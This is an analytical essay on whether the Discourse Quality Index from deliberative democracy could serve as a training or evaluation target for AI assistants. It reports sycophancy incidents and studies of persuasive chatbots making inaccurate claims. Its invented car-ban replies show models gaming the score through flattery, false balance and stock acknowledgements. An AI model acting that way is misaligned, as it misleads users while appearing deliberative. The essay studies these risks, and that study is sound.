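# Discourse Quality Measures from Deliberative Democracy as Alignment Targets for AI Assistants

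## Deliberative democracy, the Discourse Quality Index and the training of assistants

The Discourse Quality Index (DQI) is a coding scheme for political debate. A coder reads a speech and marks, among other things, how completely the speaker backs a proposal with reasons, how they treat opponents, and whether they offer anything that could bring the sides together. Four political scientists published the scheme in 2003 to study parliaments. Researchers now also have language models do the coding, which makes it practical to code text that political scientists wouldn't have time to read, including the replies of AI assistants.

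An *alignment target* is whatever an AI developer tries to make a model's behaviour match, whether by training or by testing. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) supports using a measure of debate quality as one. It names the DQI among the candidate parts of a benchmark for AI systems, and argues that developers should judge those systems by deliberative quality instead of engagement or user satisfaction. The paper is mostly about software that helps citizens talk to one another, by summarising, translating or moderating. It is not obvious that the same measure suits an assistant that answers one person's question.

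Suppose a user writes that their city's plan to ban cars from the centre is idiotic, and asks whether to vote against it. An assistant could agree and offer supporting arguments, which would probably please the user. It could decline to discuss the vote. Or it could explain what the ban would change for residents, shopkeepers and people who cannot walk far, give its supporters' best argument, and leave the decision to the user. People drawn to deliberative democracy will tend to prefer the last reply, and the DQI is attractive because it might express that preference as a number.

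### What deliberative democracy claims

Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons, listen, and are willing to revise their views before they decide. Deliberative democrats want politics to depend more on such discussion than on counting votes. They oppose the view, familiar from social choice theory, that citizens arrive with fixed preferences and a procedure adds them up. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003), which introduced the DQI, names two benefits that theorists expect from deliberation: better-informed preferences and more legitimate decisions. Whether deliberation also leads to better or more just outcomes was already disputed. Steenbergen and colleagues took no position on this and wanted an instrument that researchers could use to test it.

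Deliberation is usually contrasted with bargaining, in which politicians use threats and promises to get what they want. In *Deliberative Politics in Action* (2004), the same four researchers, Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues, applied the index to parliaments in four countries. The book opens with a Swiss example. René Rhinow, a German-speaking member of the Council of States, had proposed writing freedom of language into the constitution as an abstract principle. Many French speakers objected, and he withdrew the proposal, citing the importance of peace among the language groups. The book ranks this near the top of its scale because he gave way to a reason. If he had withdrawn in exchange for French-speaking votes on another matter, it would have been a bargain, but the withdrawal itself would have looked the same. The example from the bottom of the scale needs less interpretation. During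 an abortion debate in the German Bundestag, Claus Jäger interrupted another member to say that the speaker deserved a slap in the face.

Theories of deliberation vary, but Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes*, reduce their common core to four dimensions: rationality (people exchange arguments), interactivity (they listen and respond), equality (everyone has the same opportunity to take part) and civility. The DQI predates that summary and follows a single theory.

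### Habermas's rules for discussion

The theory is the discourse ethics of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), which holds that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in free and reasoned discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains that people enter into "discourse", in his narrow sense, when their ordinary shared understanding has broken down and they try to restore agreement by giving reasons. Anyone able to speak and act may take part, introduce or question any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs, and nobody may use coercion to stop them. These rules are meant to exclude every kind of pressure except what Habermas called the "unforced force of the better argument".

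Habermas hoped to derive from these rules the moral principle that a norm is valid when everyone affected can accept the consequences of its general observance for everyone's interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost none of his followers or critics think the derivation succeeds. Coders can still use the DQI to check whether a debate follows the rules without settling whether the rules imply anything about morality. But without an accepted derivation, anyone who wants to use the index as a standard has to defend the rules as good in their own right.

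Steenbergen and colleagues reduce the theory to six requirements. First, participation must be open. Second, speakers must justify what they assert. A justification is better the more tightly its premises connect to its conclusion, though speakers may skip steps that everyone present can fill in. Third, speakers should have the common good in view, though they may still appeal to self-interest. For example, a shopkeeper may object that the car ban would hurt her business, but she should explain to the others how her interest fits with the city's. Fourth, speakers must respect the social groups concerned, other people's demands and the arguments against their own position, because people don't listen seriously without respect. Fifth, they should aim at agreement, but since real politics often prevents consensus, it is enough to attempt a compromise that all sides could accept. Sixth, they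 should be sincere about their preferences. The DQI has no indicator for sincerity because a coder cannot observe it.

No parliament meets all six. The authors place full compliance, Habermas's "ideal speech situation", at the far end of a continuum. They think real debates will most likely never reach it, and they use the index to measure how far a particular debate falls short.

### Who made the index, and what coders score

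Marco Steenbergen, André Bächtiger, Markus Spörndli and Jürg Steiner, political scientists at the University of North Carolina and the University of Bern, developed the Discourse Quality Index. Steiner had worked since the 1960s on consociational theory, which tries to explain how culturally divided democracies such as Switzerland and the Netherlands stay stable. The theory attributed their stability partly to institutions (proportional elections, grand coalitions, federalism and minority vetoes) and partly to a "spirit of accommodation" among leaders. Steiner and colleagues admit that this expression was vague, and the project began as an attempt to define it.

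There was not much to build on. In 1997 Jürgen Gerhards had published an analysis of the abortion debate in two German newspapers. He measured how representative the actors in the articles were, how much respect they showed one another (on a five-point scale), and how many values they invoked and how well they integrated them. For justification he had only a yes-or-no code: a claim came with one or it did not. Katharina Holzinger had counted expressions of arguing and of bargaining in nine meetings about a waste incinerator in the German district of Neuss. Steenbergen and colleagues thought each had captured only part of Habermas, and objected that neither had tested whether two coders would agree. They asked four things of their own measure:

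- **Grounding in theory.** An instrument that tried to cover every conception of deliberation would be unwieldy and would contradict itself, so they picked Habermas and left the others out.
- **Observable behaviour.** Coders judge what is in the transcript and do not guess at motives.
- **Generality.** Researchers should be able to move the scheme from one setting to another. The authors suggested newspaper editorials, televised debates and focus groups.
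- **Reliability.** Instructions must be specific enough that different coders give the same speech the same marks.

To test the last of these, Steiner and Steenbergen separately coded a debate of about five hours on women's issues, held in the British House of Commons on 27 February 1998. They picked out the same 56 relevant speeches and agreed on 461 of 504 judgments, or 91.5%. This figure slightly overstates the scheme's reliability, because every speech received the same code in three of the nine categories. Without those categories, agreement falls to about 87%. The two coders had also helped to invent the scheme. The result is still respectable for judgments of this kind, and neither earlier study had reported an agreement figure.

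Coders score each speech separately, where a speech is what one person says at one point in a debate. Someone who speaks five times makes five speeches, and an interruption counts as a separate speech. Coders score only the parts of a speech that contain a *demand*, a proposal about what should or should not be done. They set aside clarifying questions and remarks unrelated to the debate. They focus on demands because discourse ethics, the theory behind the index, is about norms, and speakers use demands to say what ought to be.

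In the car-ban conversation, the user's message contains a demand, at least implicitly, that the city not adopt the plan, and implicit demands count. An assistant's advice to vote against the plan also contains a demand. But a reply that only explains what the plan would change, without recommending anything, contains none, so a coder following the 2003 instructions would leave it unscored rather than give it a low score.

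Speeches that do contain a demand receive codes on seven indicators.

| Indicator | What the coder judges | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Whether the speaker can take part without disruptive interruption | 0–1 |
| Level of justification | How completely the speaker links reasons to the demand | 0–3 |
| Content of justifications | Whether the speaker appeals to group interests or to the common good | 0–2 (a speech can receive more than one code) |
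| Respect toward groups | How the speaker talks about the groups a policy would help | 0–2 |
| Respect toward demands | How the speaker treats what others propose | 0–2 |
| Respect toward counterarguments | Whether the speaker takes up opposing arguments, and in what tone | 0–3 |
| Constructive politics | Whether the speaker offers a proposal that could bring the sides together | 0–2 |

Steiner and colleagues considered measuring respect by counting respectful terms, but rejected the idea because the same term can show quite different levels of respect depending on the situation. "The honourable gentleman", for example, can be courteous or icy. Assigning these numbers therefore requires an understanding of the debate, whether a person or a machine does the coding.

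*Deliberation in parliaments*, a critical review of research on parliamentary deliberation, describes the Discourse Quality Index as the dominant instrument for measuring it and lists applications to the European Parliament and the Spanish Congress. It also warns that hypocritical speeches could score highly, since legislators can disguise strategic positions with appeals to respect and the common good.

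### Rewards and evaluations

Developers could use such a score in two ways, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes both kinds of use. To train an assistant, a developer starts with a base model that has already learned from a large body of text and tunes it on examples of ideal responses. The developer then applies reinforcement learning. The model receives a prompt, such as the message about the car ban, and writes several replies. The developer's system rates each reply, and an update makes the model more likely to produce replies like the highly rated ones and less likely to produce replies like the others. The rating is a *reward signal*, a number that the training pushes the model to increase. In practice, developers combine several signals, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the weights they give these signals shape the model's behaviour.

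An *evaluation criterion* is a measure used to judge a finished model but not to train it. The developer collects the model's replies and scores them.

The same score can be good enough for evaluation and bad as a reward. A judge might, for example, give a point to any reply that mentions an argument on the other side. If the model hasn't been trained on this point, the replies that earn it will mostly be the more thoughtful ones, since a reply that mentions an opposing argument usually engages with it. If the point is then used as a reward, training strengthens whatever earns it. A stock sentence saying that some residents see the matter differently earns the point just as surely as a serious treatment of their reasons, and is much easier to learn. After enough training, every reply has the sentence, and the point no longer separates good replies from bad ones. Researchers call it overoptimisation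 when a score keeps rising while the quality it stood for stalls or falls.

Anthropic's test for political bias includes a criterion similar to the imaginary one. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes giving models 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair on one contested topic but from opposite political sides, and having a language model grade the answers. To decide whether an answer acknowledges opposing perspectives, the grader looks for statements with "however" and "although", as well as for a straightforward presentation of the other view. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives in 46% of its answers and Meta's Llama 4 in 31%. This comparison is probably informative because nobody rewarded the models for saying "however". Using the criterion as a reward would encourage them to add the word needlessly. Anthropic does train its models to be even-handed, but it describes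 doing so by rewarding replies that come closer to a set of written character traits.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the assistant noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter users or agree with them when it should not. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks are useful as information, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but using them as a reward can favour agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the clicks.

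Both the new reward and the tests failed. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, and its trial with a small group of users looked fine. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so this one used the same sort of evidence as the new reward and missed the same problem. A developer who trained an assistant on its DQI score and then reported that score as proof of success would be making a similar mistake.

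The line between evaluating models with a score and training them on it is also not perfectly sharp. A developer who builds twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best score hasn't trained any of them on that score, but has still selected for whatever raises it. This pressure is much weaker than in reinforcement learning, where training repeatedly adjusts the model to raise the score.

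### The argument in five premises

The case for discourse quality as an alignment target rests on five premises.

1. The indicators capture good public reasoning.
2. They fit the role of an assistant, which advises one person and has no seat in the debate.
3. Machines can code them accurately.
4. A high score goes with real deliberation.
5. This stays true when a model is trained on the score.

Using the DQI only as an evaluation criterion requires the first four, while using it as a reward requires all five. Enríquez and colleagues are close to the evaluation-only position, since they call for benchmarks and evaluation protocols.

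The premises can fail separately. A coder, human or machine, could score the car-ban reply without a mistake using a scheme that is wrong for an assistant whose job is to inform a voter. A machine could also misapply a suitable scheme by missing the user's sarcasm. Even accurate scores on suitable indicators may not show that the participants reasoned together. Flechtner (2026) challenges this last premise directly in *The Deliberative Deficit*. He ran discussions among groups of language models and found that the talk scored about as well as human deliberation, but the groups gained little in shared reasoning. He argues that measures like the DQI capture "how agents talk, not whether they reason together".

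That result concerns models that were not trained on the score, and training could weaken the connection further. A model rewarded for constructive politics might learn to add a compromise, such as an exemption for early-morning deliveries, to every reply about the car ban, even when the user can't vote for it on the ballot.

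## Justification and appeals to the common good

Of the DQI's seven indicators, level of justification comes closest to what people usually mean by a good argument. But coders judge only how completely the reasons connect to the demand, not whether the reasons are true. This matters more for an assistant than for a member of parliament, because an assistant can produce dozens of reasons in a few minutes and readers are bad at spotting the false ones.

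### Four levels of justification

The scale depends on complete inferences. An inference is complete when the speaker gives a reason and links it to the demand by making clear why the proposal would help bring about or prevent some result. Steenbergen and colleagues illustrate each level with a speech from the House of Commons debate of 27 February 1998.

| Code | What the speech contains | Example from the debate |
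|---|---|---|
| 0, none | A demand and no reason | Cheryl Gillan wants the government to keep supporting "fair play for women" and does not say why |
| 1, inferior | A reason with no link to the demand, or only illustrations | Jacqui Lait suggests that if parents need no receipts, they could spend the childcare allowance on washing machines |
| 2, qualified | One complete inference | David Rendel favours separate taxation of men and women because it helps abused women find the courage to leave |
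| 3, sophisticated | At least two complete inferences | Beverley Hughes wants family-friendly employment policies to cover fathers and gives three reasons |

Hughes argued that some parents want to look after their own children, that combining work and childcare gets much harder with two or three children than with one, and that many children benefit from spending the day with their father. The first reason does not mention employers, but everyone in the chamber could work out that a father who wants to look after his children needs a job that allows it. Coders may fill in a missing step like this when they have no reasonable doubt that all the participants understand it. They could not do the same for Gillan, because they doubted that other MPs would find her rationale obvious.

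Scores of 1 and 2 are harder to tell apart than they look in the table. Steenbergen and colleagues mark Lait down because she backs her suggestion with neither argument nor evidence. Rendel offers no evidence either, but he links the tax rule to the woman's courage and her courage to her escape. Lait leaves her listeners to infer that nobody could check how parents spent the money. A coder who thought this step obvious could reasonably give her a 2. It is not surprising that the two coders agreed on only 73% of the speeches for this indicator, their lowest rate for any indicator.

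An argument with one complete inference scores 2, however many incomplete ones it also contains. An argument with two complete inferences scores 3, whether they support the same demand or different ones, and further reasons don't raise the score. An assistant that tells the user to vote against the car ban and to write to a councillor, with one reason for each, therefore scores higher than an assistant that gives only the same reason for voting.

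### Complete, true and persuasive reasons

Suppose that the city's plan exempts ambulances and leaves bus passes alone, but diverts the centre's traffic onto an old bridge that cannot carry it. The user asks whether to vote against the plan, and three assistants all recommend doing so:

- "Vote against it. The ban covers ambulances, so emergency patients will wait longer for help. It also ends free bus passes for pensioners, so many of them will be stuck at home."
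- "Vote against it. It sends all the traffic over the old river bridge, which can't bear the load, so the bridge could collapse."
- "Vote against it. After one town banned cars, a bakery closed. In another it was a florist, in a third a shoe shop", and so on through a dozen towns.

The ambulance reply gets a 3 because it contains two complete inferences, although both start from a false claim. The bridge reply gets a 2 because it gives only one reason, although that reason is true and serious enough to settle the matter for most people. The list of closed shops is by far the longest reply, but it gets a 1 because it gives examples without explaining why the bans closed those shops or why the same would happen here. It might still be the most persuasive of the three to a user who already dislikes the plan.

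A coder can correctly rank the ambulance reply above the bridge reply because the DQI does not code the substance of arguments. Steenbergen and colleagues acknowledge this omission, and that critics think Habermas pays too little attention to substance. They advise coders to write notes on substance next to the scores. The notes are useful to a researcher who reads them while studying a debate, but not to a model in training, which receives only the score. Parliament also has a safeguard that a private conversation lacks, because a supporter of the plan would probably correct an MP who claimed that the ban covered ambulances.

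Developers also need to check what a ready-made "justification" score measures. In *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*, Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and human annotators rate contributions to online discussions among citizens. The raters scored justification by how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, that a contribution used examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point. The list of closed shops would score well on this criterion and the bridge warning badly, the reverse of their order on the DQI.

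### Group interests and the common good

Coders record separately whose good the speaker appeals to. The content of a justification can receive four codes:

- **0:** the speaker mentions the interests of a particular group or constituency.
- **1:** the speaker mentions neither group interests nor the common good.
- **2a:** the speaker appeals to the common good as the greatest good for the greatest number.
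- **2b:** the speaker appeals to the common good as help for the worst off.

Code 2a requires an explicit phrase such as "the best for society", or some other statement about costs or benefits to society as a whole. Code 2b is based on the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which Steenbergen and colleagues take to mean that helping the least advantaged serves the common good. A reference to a group that clearly belongs in this category, such as poor women, is enough, even if the speaker doesn't use the words "least advantaged".

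One speech can receive 0, 2a and 2b together, so the codes are not steps on a single scale. Jackie Ballard's speech criticising the government's cut to single-parent benefit received all three. She pointed out that single parents on income support have no savings to fall back on (2b) and said that forcing carers out to work was not in society's best interests (2a). Her speech also received a 0 because, like the other 55 speeches that the coders scored, it referred to the interests of a group.

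The paper's overall index for this debate leaves out the group-interest code because every speech had it, so it could not distinguish between them. The index merges 2a and 2b into a single yes-or-no indicator of whether the speaker appealed to the common good. On this version, speaking for a group does not lower the score as long as the speaker also mentions the wider good. If only some of a set of assistant replies mention group interests, a developer would have to decide whether a 0 should lower the score, and the paper gives no general rule for this.

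The decision would affect a lot of ordinary advice. Suppose the user adds that she owns a shop in the centre, and the assistant replies, "Vote against it, because your customers come by car, so your takings will fall." This is a complete inference, so it earns a 2 for level of justification, but it gets a 0 for content. The 2003 instructions refer to groups and constituencies, so the coder has to treat her as one of the city's shopkeepers or as a group of one. No other code fits better, because the reply mentions only her interest. "Vote against it, because it's badly drafted" would get a 1 for content, although it is less useful to her.

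Under discourse ethics, the shopkeeper would have to show how her interest fits with the city's. The coding rule requires only an explicit mention of the common good. If the assistant added that the city as a whole would lose more in trade than it gained in cleaner air, the reply would be coded 2a whether or not this was true. A reference to people who cannot walk far would earn both the lowest code, because they are a group, and one of the highest, because they are plausibly among the worst off.

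### The case for rewarding reasons

Despite these faults, there is a good argument for rewarding an assistant that gives reasons, because users can check them. A user who hears that the bridge cannot bear the load can look for the engineers' report, ask whether lorries could take another route, or decide that the city should strengthen the bridge and keep the plan. If the assistant says only that the plan is idiotic, the user can do little more than agree or disagree. Reasons also let other people check the assistant. A journalist who collects a thousand replies about the ban can discover that the assistant keeps getting the ambulance exemption wrong. Flattery and a confident tone can also influence users, but they leave much less to dispute.

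Some evidence suggests that the reasons a chatbot gives affect whether it persuades people. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes earlier research in which people explained why they believed a conspiracy theory and a chatbot responded with counterarguments to their explanation. The chatbot weakened the belief when it gave factual counterevidence, but not when the researchers told it to persuade without any.

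Results from elections are more mixed. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. In Canada, the chatbot supporting the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised the share of participants who said they would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points. When the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence, the increase was 2.5 points. The same instruction made no significant difference to vote choice when the chatbot supported Poilievre's opponent, Mark Carney, or either candidate in Poland.

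The Poilievre result is the clearest sign on this measure that facts persuade voters, but it is also less reassuring than it looks. Lin and colleagues report that chatbots supporting candidates on the political right, such as Poilievre, made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

### Do dense replies persuade more, and are they less accurate?

Rewarding justification could teach a model to give more reasons whether or not they are true, because coders count inferences without checking them. Two large sets of experiments on political persuasion come close to testing this. They counted the fact-checkable claims in a conversation, not complete inferences, but a chatbot that gives more reasons will usually make more claims.

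In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. The researchers also randomly varied the models' instructions, telling some to use stories, some to appeal to the listener's moral values, and some only to be as persuasive as possible. The most effective instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the instruction only to persuade. Appeals to moral values were less effective than the instruction only to persuade.

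The researchers then used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version of it with web search to rate their accuracy. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their ratings correlated with the models' at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy, which is good enough for comparing conditions. Across the different instructions, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

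Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the most persuasive models were less accurate when told to use information. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under that instruction and fewer than 10 under the others. Its accuracy was 62% with the instruction and 78% without it. GPT-4.5's accuracy was 56% with the instruction and 70% without it in one experiment, and 72% and 82% in another.

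In a part of the study that resembles training on a score, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn, versions of Meta's Llama wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the researchers sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points. It also added about one claim per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although the researchers had selected only for persuasion. The loss is small, but picking the best of a dozen replies optimizes much less strongly than reinforcement learning. When the researchers instead trained Llama to imitate persuasive conversations, it became 4.9 points more accurate and no more persuasive, so training on persuasive material does not always reduce accuracy.

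The false claims do not seem to have persuaded people. After Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. They also told one model to fabricate information, and it was no more persuasive than the same model given the usual instruction to use facts. This test is weak, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the models most likely ran out of accurate claims and added inaccurate ones.

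The later experiments compared chatbots with skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations from four experiments. In three of the experiments, the persuaders argued about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the chatbots moved them by 4.6 points more. The chatbots averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters 54.

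To test whether this difference explained the result, the researchers made some of the chatbots write at roughly human length and speed, which cut their claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The debaters had by then received about eight hours of coaching. The unrestricted chatbots still beat them by 4.1 points, but the restricted ones tied with them.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than word count did, so length alone does not explain the effect. But 13 averages are not many, and the restriction on the chatbots changed the length and speed of their replies as well as the number of claims. It is fairly safe to conclude that dense replies persuade more, but less certain why. Each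 claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument a particular listener cares about, or people may take many arguments as a sign of a strong case.

Dense replies can still be accurate. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. The drop in accuracy that the 2025 study found is a risk when developers push a model to say more, and its size depends on the model.

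Participants hardly noticed errors, which is more troubling for the argument in favour of reasons. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked them whether their partner had lied or made things up, their answers were almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. A user may never check a false claim about ambulances, even if checking it would be easy. The experiments may exaggerate the problem, since people in a paid chat with a median length of 14 minutes have little reason to look anything up. Someone deciding how to vote might take more care, or less if they use the assistant every day.

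The chatbots' persuasive effect also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. This is somewhat reassuring about a single conversation, but less so if the vote is next week or the user asks the assistant about politics every day.

None of these experiments scored replies with the DQI, whose justification score depends on inferences rather than claims. A conversation with 37 claims could consist entirely of illustrations and score no higher than 1, while the two sentences about ambulances and bus passes already earn a 3. Since coders stop counting at two complete inferences, a model trained on this score would have no direct incentive to flood the user with facts, though it might add a third or fourth reason in case the judge missed one. The score would also give it no incentive to make any of its reasons true.

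A developer could fix part of this by counting only inferences whose factual premises have been checked and found true. The ambulance reply would then score zero, and the bridge reply would still score one. The 2025 study suggests that machines can do such checking at scale, although predictions, such as how long patients will wait, are harder to check than the text of a plan. The check would still not measure how much a reason matters. An assistant could tell the user to vote against the ban because new road signs will cost money and drivers will need time to learn new routes. Both reasons are true, so this reply would score higher than the bridge reply, which gives only one.

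## Respect for groups, demands and counterarguments

A model rewarded only for justification could learn to give reasons for its own advice and ignore everyone else's. The DQI's three indicators of respect measure what such a model would neglect. Steenbergen and colleagues consider respect toward counterarguments especially important, because people can't weigh the alternatives without considering the case for them.

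### Three scales and one generous rule

| Code | Respect toward groups | Respect toward demands | Respect toward counterarguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only negative statements about the group | Only negative statements about the demand | The speaker ignores them |
| 1 | No explicit praise or criticism | No explicit praise or criticism | The speaker mentions them but disparages them or the people who hold them |
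| 2 | At least one positive statement | At least one positive statement | The speaker mentions them neutrally |
| 3 | – | – | The speaker mentions them and explicitly values them |

On each scale, one positive statement is enough for the top code, even if the speaker also makes negative ones. An MP who praised single parents in one sentence and then criticized them for ten minutes would get a 2 for respect toward groups. Steenbergen and colleagues knew that this was crude and that a five-point scale, like the one Gerhards had used for newspapers, would capture the balance of praise and criticism more precisely, but they had found that such a scale could be unreliable when the differences were subtle.

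In the 1998 House of Commons debate, the minister Harriet Harman proposed a second pension on top of the state pension. Jacqui Lait raised a concern about equal funding of pensions for men and women. Harman replied that Lait "raises an important issue" and that the pensions review was discussing it with actuaries. The coders gave this a 3, the highest code for respect toward counterarguments, although Harman did not say whether Lait was right or, if she was, how that would affect the proposal.

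These examples show how the coders applied the lower codes. Teresa Gorman got a 2 for "I hear what the hon. Lady says". Michael Fabricant got a 1 because he told an opponent sarcastically that she was "absolutely right" and then attacked her party. Jane Griffiths is the example of ignoring a counterargument, even though she appeared to answer it. When Robert Syms asked her whether the position of women had improved under Conservative governments, she replied that she saw no reason for complacency, which did not answer his question.

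Coders skip the demand scale when a speaker plainly agrees with the demand. They skip the counterargument scale when nobody has raised a counterargument and the speaker does not anticipate one. In the 1998 debate, both coders thought the counterargument scale applied to only five of the 56 speeches. Their agreement on this scale, corrected for chance, was the lowest for any indicator (kappa = 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is unfortunate because the counterargument scale is probably the most useful of the three for judging an assistant.

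### Why the index leaves out politeness

Steenbergen and colleagues consider politeness a possible fourth kind of respect. They do not score it because institutions often require courtesy, so a courteous speech is weak evidence of what the speaker thinks of an opponent. They allow that politeness might be worth measuring in some settings, but only with extreme care.

An assistant's courtesy has a similar origin, since developers train it in. If every reply thanks the user, readers cannot tell from the thanks which replies took her argument seriously. Courtesy therefore should not count as evidence of respect for an argument, although *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that politeness can look like sycophancy and still be beneficial. The same problem can arise with the phrases that do earn a high DQI score, because a model can just as easily call every argument important.

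*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) gave four models contributions of known quality, such as right and wrong answers to maths problems and stronger and weaker moral arguments, presented as coming from users who ranged from children to professors. The researchers estimated how much praise each contribution deserved, given its quality and what one would expect from that person. Deserved praise was almost 200 times higher in the tenth of cases that deserved the most than in the tenth that deserved the least, while GPT-5.4's actual praise was about four times higher.

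GPT-5.4 praised users excessively in 15.1% of its replies overall, but in 53.9% of its replies about moral reasoning. Most of the excess praise was for the user's argument or answer ("That's a strong argument") rather than for the user as a person. People will disagree about how much praise is too much, and two experienced schoolteachers agreed only moderately with the authors' judgments (average kappa 0.45). Still, the pattern is a problem for the DQI, because models overpraise most where clear standards are lacking, as in politics, and they do it with the kind of phrase that coders reward.

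### Six replies to the shopkeeper

Suppose the shopkeeper writes, "The car ban is idiotic. My customers come by car. The council says the air will be cleaner. Should I vote against it?" Her message includes arguments from both sides. In the table below, the demand score applies to whichever demand the reply rejects.

| Behaviour | Reply | Demands (0–2) | Counterarguments (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
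| Politeness | "Good morning, and thank you for writing! Vote for it, because there will be fewer accidents." | 1 | 0 |
| Agreement | "Vote against it. Your customers come by car, so your takings will fall." | 1 | 0 |
| Flattery, agreeing with her | "Vote against it. You've seen through an idiotic plan, and the talk of clean air is nonsense." | 0 | 1 |
| Flattery, disagreeing with her | "Vote for it, because there will be fewer accidents. Your point about customers is brilliant, though." | 1 | 3 |
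| False balance | "Vote against it, because engineers found that the old bridge can't bear the extra traffic. The councillor who thinks it looks strong enough makes an equally good case." | 1 | 3 |
| Respect | "Vote for it, because there will be fewer accidents. You're right to worry about your customers, and some may go elsewhere. But the car park by the station will stay open, five minutes from your shop." | 1 | 3 |

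The scale rightly gives a low score to the polite reply, which ignores the only argument the shopkeeper gave. It also marks down the reply that simply agrees with her, because that reply ignores the council's argument about clean air. The flattering reply that calls the council's argument nonsense scores a point higher because it mentions the argument.

The last three replies get the same score, although only one of them helps the shopkeeper judge how much her argument should count. The falsely balanced reply is particularly bad because it treats an impression of the bridge as equal to an engineering test, and it gets a 3 for doing so. An assistant that said the councillor was wrong, and explained why, would probably get a 1, because the rules do not distinguish between refuting an argument and sneering at it. The assistant could get a 3 instead by adding that the councillor had raised an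 important issue.

Agreement is not always sycophantic. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement as echoing a user's false claim when the model would otherwise have given a different answer. On a question like the car ban, which may have no correct answer, the natural equivalent is changing advice to suit the user. A coder who reads only one reply cannot tell whether the assistant has done this.

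### When the user has the facts wrong

Suppose that the shopkeeper instead objects that the ban will keep ambulances out of the centre, when in fact the plan exempts them. An assistant that recommends the plan could respond to her in several ways:

- "You're wrong about the ambulances. The plan exempts them." This gets a 1.
- "The plan exempts ambulances." This gets a 2.
- "You're right to ask about ambulances, because delays can kill. The plan exempts them." This gets a 3.
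- "You raise an important point about ambulances being shut out, but there will be fewer accidents." This also gets a 3.

A considerate adviser would probably give the third reply. It values the shopkeeper's concern for patients and corrects her claim about the plan, so respect does not require leaving the mistake alone. But the fourth reply scores just as well and leaves her misinformed. It is also easier to produce if the assistant doesn't know the plan well.

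Training can push models towards replies of that kind. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models on conversations in which they had rewritten the assistant's replies to sound warmer while aiming to keep the same content. They then tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on average, and 11 points higher when the user had stated a false belief. In one example from the researchers' summary, a warm reply about the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack calls coughing "an interesting response".

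When the researchers trained three of the models to be direct and emotionally neutral, those models did about as well as the originals or better, so retraining alone does not explain why the warm models did worse. Courtesy may not be the cause either, because the warm replies also contained empathy, informal language and validation, and the experiment does not separate their effects. Validation is the most worrying candidate here because the top code for respect toward counterarguments requires a speaker to express appreciation for an argument they reject.

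### When a demand would take away a group's rights

The respect scales can also conflict. Suppose a user says that people on benefits should lose their vote on the car ban because they don't pay for the roads. One assistant replies, "That's a shameful idea. People on benefits have to live with the result, and they have as much right to vote on it as you do." Another replies, "That's an interesting proposal, and the city should give it a proper debate."

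The first assistant gets a 0 for respect toward the demand and a 2 for respect toward the group, because it explicitly affirms the group's rights. The second gets a 2 for the demand and a 1 for the group, because it says nothing about the group. If a developer added the two scores, the second assistant, which welcomed the proposal, would score one point higher. The first could match it by dropping the word "shameful" and keeping its reasons, which might be sensible if it hopes to change the user's mind. But it would still be strange for defending people's right to vote to score the same as inviting a debate on removing it.

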